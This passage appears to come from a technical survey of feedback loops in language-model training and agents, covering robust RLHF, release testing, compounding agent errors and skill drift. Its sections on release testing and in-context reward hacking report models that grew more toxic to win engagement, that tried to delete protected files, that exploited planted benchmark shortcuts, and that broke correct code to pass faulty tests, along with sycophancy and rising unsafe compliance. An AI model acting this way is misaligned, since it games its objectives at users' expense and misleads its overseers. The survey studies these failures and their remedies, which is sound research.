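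A company can also prepare for prompts it has not seen yet by using a robust objective, which maximises the reward under the worst mix of prompts within some range instead of the average under the old mix. Suppose 90% of questions concern billing and 10% concern lost parcels. Model A scores 0.90 on billing and 0.50 on parcels, while model B scores 0.85 and 0.80. On the old mix, A is slightly better, averaging 0.86 against 0.845. If parcels could rise to 30% of questions, A's average could fall to 0.78 but B's only to 0.835, so B is better under a robust objective. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes 2025 work by Mandal and others that applies this idea to RLHF and supports it with theory. A robust objective protects against a change in the mix of questions, but not against a reward that is wrong for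 all of them.

### Combining imperfect sources

Shi and colleagues themselves study feedback from several sources, such as annotators, experts and automated judges. They compare each source with an ideal rater and let $\omega$ be the most that any source's preference probabilities deviate from the ideal in total, over $K$ rounds. With $M$ sources, their method has regret of order

$$\sqrt{K/M}+\omega,$$

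and they prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. With 10,000 rounds, four sources and $\omega=10$, this is about 60, leaving out constants. Their method weights the comparisons to limit how far errors can distort the fit. Simply pooling all the labels as if they were unbiased can cost as much as $\omega\sqrt K$, or 1,000.

Adding sources reduces only the first term. A bias that recurs in every round makes $\omega$ grow in proportion to $K$, as do ratings that stay false indefinitely. The guarantee then allows a steady loss, regardless of the number of sources.

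Independent disagreement is much less of a problem in training. Nie and colleagues asked three annotators to judge each pair of answers. On a test set of unanimous pairs, reward models scored about 71% whether they were trained on one randomly chosen label per pair or only on unanimous pairs. Testing, however, needed labels that the annotators agreed on. When tested on single labels, the reward model trained on unanimous pairs scored 59%, no better than an untrained one.

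Meta's team also found persistent biases in thumbs-up ratings. Users often skipped the rating after a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so a model trained on ratings favoured long answers over questions, the opposite of Composer's error. Users also tended to rate at the end of a conversation, where compliments and goodbyes are common. The team therefore used predicted ratings only to help rank candidate answers for a training set, not as a direct reward. Annotators' preferences were the main signal for the ranking.

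### Waiting for longer-term outcomes

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues had linked quick reactions to later use. An increase of ten percentage points in a new user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

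These are correlations, and the effects of training are tiny on the same scale. If the ratio counts hearts per message, a 28% increase from a base of 0.1% is a rise of 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. Han and colleagues also warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from individual answers.

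Slow outcomes also conflict with fast training. At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor could release about 67 more versions before it learned whether a user was still active after two weeks, so the data would be far from on-policy. Slow outcomes are easier to use for checking whether a quick proxy still works than for training directly. Retention is itself a proxy, since people may return to an assistant because it flatters them.

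### Testing before each release

Testing a model before release can catch problems that its reward misses, if the tests don't depend on the same reward. Nie and colleagues learned this from the twelfth version of their model. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored the new version's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, active users' engagement fell by 2.9%.

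The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a sign of possible overfitting. The next three versions stayed within the limit and again increased engagement. This is encouraging, but the limit is based on a single failure, and higher engagement does not show that users were better off.

OpenAI also changed its release process. It says that problems with honesty, reliability or personality can now block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and that it is adding sycophancy tests. The company also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. Cursor's automated tests fit into a five-hour cycle, but people would find it difficult to test every checkpoint carefully at that speed.

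Tests also have to cover behaviour that the feedback never mentions. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on feedback from simulated users who accepted its refusals and often praised them. In one version, the model answered a prompt and received feedback, and training then moved its word probabilities towards those it would have had if it had seen the feedback first. The updated model repeated the process. On a separate test of 440 unsafe requests, its compliance rate rose from 31% to as much as 55%, and to 64% in another version.

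Unlike Williams and Carroll's simulated users, these users gave the model no incentive to misbehave. The result is limited because the training prompts were 20 harmful requests and the researchers reported the checkpoints that scored highest for misbehaviour. The effect also appeared with harmless prompts that an algorithm had selected to produce it, but not with randomly generated ones. In related runs that used a fixed comment instead of a simulated user, performance on mathematics and instruction-following stayed intact, so a release test of only those abilities would have missed the change.

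## Language-model agents whose actions change their own inputs

A model's behaviour can also drift within minutes, during a single task, while its weights stay the same. This is a self-induced shift, because the results of the agent's actions stay in its context and affect its later steps. An agent handling a refund, for example, might look up the order, read the policy, issue the payment and write to the customer. If it looks up the wrong customer's order, every later step is based on that order.

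### How mistakes compound

Suppose an agent learned by imitating expert staff and makes a mistake on 1% of steps in the situations that staff usually reach. If it recovers at once from every mistake, it makes an average of $\varepsilon T=0.5$ mistakes in a task of $T=50$ steps, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate. But experts rarely make the agent's mistakes, so their records contain few examples of how to recover. In the worst case, one mistake spoils every remaining step. The first mistake can come at any of $T$ steps, with probability at most about $\varepsilon$ each time, and costs at most $T$ steps, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

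$$\varepsilon T^2 = 0.01\times 50^2 = 25.$$

This bound is pessimistic. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of making its first mistake at each step and never recovers, it gets about 11 of the 50 steps wrong on average. That is still about 22 times the average of 0.5 wrong steps it would make if it recovered immediately after each mistake. Without recovery, when mistakes are rare, doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number of wrong steps.

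DAgger, a method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, adds the missing situations to the training data. The agent acts, an expert labels the situations it reached with the right action, and the agent retrains on all the labels so far. After several rounds, the data include examples of how to recover from the agent's own mistakes. The proof resembles the one for stable mixtures of models. It shows that if regret over the rounds is low, at least one of the agents trained along the way makes few mistakes in the situations it creates itself, provided that training could produce such an agent.

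If an expert could undo any single mistake in at most $u$ steps, the bound becomes about $u\varepsilon T$. With $u=3$, the bound is 1.5 bad steps instead of 25. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as a payment to the wrong account, and then $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left in the task. DAgger also needs an expert willing to label the agent's failures round after round.

Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that ordinary imitation can avoid the quadratic growth too. Their result is for log-loss, the usual training loss for language models, which penalises a model for giving the expert's action a low probability. Summed over a demonstration, log-loss measures the probability the model gives to the whole sequence of actions. A good fit therefore limits the chance that the agent departs from the expert anywhere in the task, not just the average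 error per step. With $N$ candidate policies and $n$ demonstrations, this chance is of order $(\ln N)/n$, however long the task is. For a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, it is about 1.4%, ignoring constant factors.

The simplest version of the result requires that the expert always act the same way in the same situation, that one of the candidates match the expert, and that the environment stay as it was during the demonstrations. It also requires the same policy to serve every step, so that $N$ doesn't grow with the length of the task. If each step can lose one unit, the total loss still grows like $T$, though not like $T^2$.

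### Mistakes that the model reads back

A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per step that never recovers from errors has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, this rises to 693 steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this relation and show that accuracy doesn't stay constant. They used a simple task in which the model looked up a word's number in a list each turn and added it to a running total. When answering without reasoning, even the best Qwen3 and Gemma3 models had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

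To test how a model's earlier errors affect its later answers, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurately the models performed the hundredth addition, which was scored separately from the earlier ones. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a long history without errors, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. In this task, Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

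An agent's history sometimes contains the only copy of a fact it needs. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, process 400 records and number each one. Without any change to its history, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to a single number in the history, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct number preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

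The reminder came from software that already had the answer. A refund agent could get a similar reminder from the order database, but no such record exists for many of the judgements an agent makes along the way. Extra context can also do harm. Serval listed the codes the model had already seen to help it spot duplicates. The model missed fewer of them, but the numbering now failed in all 20 runs.

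Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, describe such cases by multiplying an existing error by a factor at each step. With a factor of 0.9, an error shrinks to 35% of its original size in ten steps, while with 1.1 it grows 2.6-fold. Serval's counter behaved as if the factor were 1. Checking results reduces the number of new errors, and rolling back to an earlier state removes old ones, but neither guarantees a factor below 1. Cai and colleagues offer the factor as a way of thinking about agents, since nobody can measure it for a real chain of reasoning.

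### In-context reward hacking

An agent can also get better at its stated goal while doing more harm. Pan, Jones and colleagues named this in-context reward hacking in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). Unlike the reward failures in the previous section, it requires no training. They identified two mechanisms. In output refinement, the agent keeps revising its output in response to feedback. For example, GPT-4 rewrote tweets to attract more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. In policy refinement, the agent changes its plan when something blocks it. For example, GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files to complete more of a deletion task. Neither larger models nor more careful prompts removed the effect.

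Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, repeated the tweet experiment with GPT-3.5 judging engagement in place of real readers. The table shows the share of runs in which toxicity tended to rise, which would be about half if toxicity had no tendency either way.

| Model | No safeguard | Told to put safety first | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 42% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 70% | 37% |
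| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 35% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% | 70% | 53% |

Telling the models to put safety first worked for Qwen but had little effect on GPT-4. The largest open model had the worst result, although its percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 20 runs.

LCO has the model list likely risks before it starts. It then generates several candidate outputs, recombines them and selects one that is both safe and effective. In simulated tasks with tools, LCO reduced the share of GPT-4's runs with unsafe behaviour from 22% to 7%. A later comparison in the same paper gives 0.7% for LCO with GPT-4, so the exact figure is uncertain. With three candidates, a task needed about 24 model calls instead of five and took more than three times as long.

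Wan and colleagues also made the simulated tools fail at random. GPT-3.5 behaved unsafely in 10% of runs when there were no tool errors and in 32% when there were up to two per run. This increase fits the idea that obstacles push an agent towards riskier plans. However, GPT-4 showed no such increase, and GPT-3.5's rate fell to 8% with up to three errors per run, perhaps because it gave up sooner.

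More recent models have a related weakness. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 184 programming problems and swapped the expected results of two of the tests. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed, possibly a faulty one, and could revise the program. Hidden, correct tests determined the score.

| Model | First program | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 3 | After 8 |
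|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 73.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 59.7% | 55.3% | 51.2% |

Claude kept improving on a similar set of problems when all the tests were correct. With faulty tests, its errors built up, while GPT-5 often broke its program in one round and repaired it in the next. One program for finding prime numbers came to treat 0 as prime because a faulty test required it. Reward hacking may be too strong a term for some of this behavior, since a programmer who sees a failing test usually assumes the test is right. But the models also discarded correct programs when nothing in the problem description contradicted them.

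Prompting still does little to prevent more blatant reward hacking. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and classed 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents as reward hacking. Instructions that stressed valid methods lowered this rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The shortcuts were there from the start, so the benchmark measures how readily agents exploit them, not the effect of repeated feedback.

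### Language models as bandit players

An agent that chooses among options has to explore, as a router does. In bandit experiments from 2024, most prompts failed to make language models adapt to the rewards they observed. The exception was GPT-4, then among the most advanced models, with an elaborate prompt. *Efficient Sequential Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and Zhu, 2024) summarises those experiments and reports a similar pattern in much smaller models, whose choices were good at first because of their general knowledge but did not improve. These models are too old to show how well today's models explore.

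Chen, Zhang and Zhu propose combining a language model with a classical bandit algorithm. In each round, the system takes the action recommended by one or the other, and the bandit algorithm learns from the outcome either way. The system relies heavily on the model at first and shifts towards the algorithm as the algorithm improves. One version follows a fixed schedule, while another uses inverse-propensity weights to learn from rewards which one to rely on.

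In a test on Amazon products, the system had to pick a correct tag from 13,330 and learned only whether its choice was right. An algorithm that starts with no prior knowledge rarely guesses a correct tag, so it has few successes to learn from, and the language model's advice supplied them. The combination earned an average reward of 0.336, against 0.054 for the baselines, and called the model in 1.5% of about 1.2 million rounds. On a second task with 311 options, the combination earned at least 0.171, compared with 0.124 for the best model alone and 0.118 for the algorithm alone.

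For selection rules of this kind, theorists have proved bounds on the regret against the better adviser, provided the bandit algorithm still learns well when the system follows it only some of the time. The bounds also assume that one fixed function gives the expected loss of every choice. If rewards change late in a run, a system on a fixed schedule has by then almost stopped consulting the model, and the bandit algorithm has learned mostly from old data. A company would have to add discounting or a sliding window, with the drawbacks described for routers.

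### Skills that go out of date

Web agents increasingly save procedures that worked, such as a short program that opens a form and fills it in, and reuse them later. If the website moves a button, the saved procedure may fail. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this with 355 tasks on three self-hosted systems: GitLab for software projects, Magento for online shops and WordPress for websites. The task, the functions it needed and the criteria for success stayed the same while the site changed in three ways. It moved to another version or theme, its layout and underlying page code changed, or pop-ups blocked the agent's clicks.

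Four skill-learning methods collected skills on the original sites. The table gives their success rates, using three language models.

| Method | Original site | Original, new layout | Original, pop-ups | New version | New version, new layout | New version, pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 50.1% | 43.4% | 22.5% | 41.3% | 37.7% | 16.9% |
| ASI | 53.7% | 48.8% | 24.4% | 41.8% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
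| SkillWeaver | 35.1% | 28.8% | 15.6% | 17.8% | 13.9% | 9.7% |
| WALT | 46.8% | 43.5% | 25.5% | 41.2% | 32.7% | 19.1% |

Stale skills explain only part of this. On the new versions, ASI averaged 0.10 skill calls per task without pop-ups and 0.05 with them, so at most one task in ten involved a skill. Yet pop-ups lowered its success rate by 26 points, and much of that fall must come from pop-ups interfering with ordinary browsing. Still, when agents did call a skill, it failed more often under every kind of change. Skill calls failed 10% of the time on unaltered pages, 17% with new layouts and 28% with pop-ups.

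The benchmark comes with a theorem about an idealised agent called SWOP. This agent estimates from a sliding window of recent tasks which actions work, and it pays a penalty for departing from the habits that its old skills suggest. Let $K$ be the number of tasks and $V$ the total change in rewards and in how pages respond to actions. The agent's dynamic regret is then at most of order

$$K^{2/3}(V+1)^{1/3},$$

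up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 tasks and $V=1$ this is about 126, before constants that grow with the number of page states and actions. As with routers, regret grows linearly if the site changes at a steady rate. The theorem requires a finite set of states, a fixed set of actions in each state, and a window chosen in advance by someone who knows $V$. Its standard of comparison is the best agent that pays the same penalty for abandoning old habits.

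A real browser agent meets few of these conditions, so Chen and colleagues also built a practical method, MPCR, which doesn't change the stored skills. At each step it proposes up to two actions, checks whether the current page allows them and has a language model rank them. With GPT-5 mini and ASI's skills, MPCR raised the average success rate from 37.9% to 41.3%. On new versions with pop-ups, the rate rose only from 17.8% to 20.0%. The theorem doesn't apply to MPCR because it has no sliding window of estimated rewards. Chen and colleagues point out that MPCR's lead in avoided failures grew during the tests, as the theory would suggest, but any method with a higher success rate would produce that pattern.

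### Which repairs carry guarantees

| Repair | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Damage grows like $T$, not $T^2$ | An expert labels the agent's own situations, and single mistakes are cheap to undo |
| Log-loss imitation | Chance of leaving the expert's path doesn't grow with $T$ | Training can reproduce the expert, and the environment stays fixed |
| Bandit algorithm with a model's advice | Regret bounds for related selection rules | Expected losses stay fixed |
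| SWOP | Dynamic regret of order $K^{2/3}(V+1)^{1/3}$ | Finite states, fixed actions, known $V$ |
| MPCR, LCO, reminders, dropping old turns | None | |

Dropping old turns is the easiest of these fixes, and Sinha and colleagues found that it reduced the copying of mistakes in models that didn't reason. It suits tasks in which each step needs only recent information. Some records in Serval's ledger repeated others from 300 steps earlier, and a model that kept only the last 100 steps could not have recognised them. Similarly, a refund agent could pay twice if the turn recording the first payment has been dropped. Keeping confirmed facts outside the transcript and supplying them at each step avoids this problem, as long as the extra text doesn't cause new errors.

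Training on misleading feedback also helps. When Chen, Chen and colleagues added wrong test results to the training histories of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it solved 50.5% of the problems with faulty tests after eight revisions, compared with 41.4% without this training. On a separate benchmark its score fell by half a point. Their method trains the model on single next steps from stored histories, which an earlier model produced. The new model will reach different situations, so compounding error could return. They prove that the resulting loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most

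$$2\sqrt2\,(T+1)\sqrt{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ limits the KL divergence between the new model and the earlier one in every situation. For three turns and $\eta=0.0005$ the bound is 0.25. The measured divergence stayed below 0.0005 during training, but that was an average, and the theorem needs the limit to hold everywhere.

Other theoretical results rely on assumptions that exclude this difficulty. *Sparsity Is Necessary* (Majumdar, 2026) bounds the loss of an agent with $M$ tools, of which only $k$ matter, by a term of order $k\sqrt{(\log M)/T}$ after $T$ steps of data. With 10,000 tools, five useful ones and 10,000 steps, this is about 0.15 before constants. The bound assumes that the distribution of tasks is fixed and that a small error in choosing tools never leads to a very different sequence of actions. The second assumption might fail for a refund agent.

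Ordinary code can provide a simpler guarantee by limiting what the agent can change. In the ranking system that *Let the Agent Steer* (2026) describes, a language model proposes a factor by which to scale the system's penalty weights, and the software keeps that factor between 0.5 and 2. Ten successive doublings could still multiply a weight by about 1,000, so the system also keeps the weights themselves within fixed limits. Similarly, a refund agent could have a cap on each payment and another on the daily total. Such limits bound the damage from a runaway loop but do not improve the decisions made within them.

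For everything else, a company has to test the agent over many rounds of feedback. The number of rounds matters. In the test with faulty feedback, GPT-5 scored eight points higher after two revisions than after one, and Claude's first program showed no sign of the decline that followed. If 300 independent runs produce no serious failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This bound applies to runs of the same length, with the same tools and with users who react as the simulated ones did.
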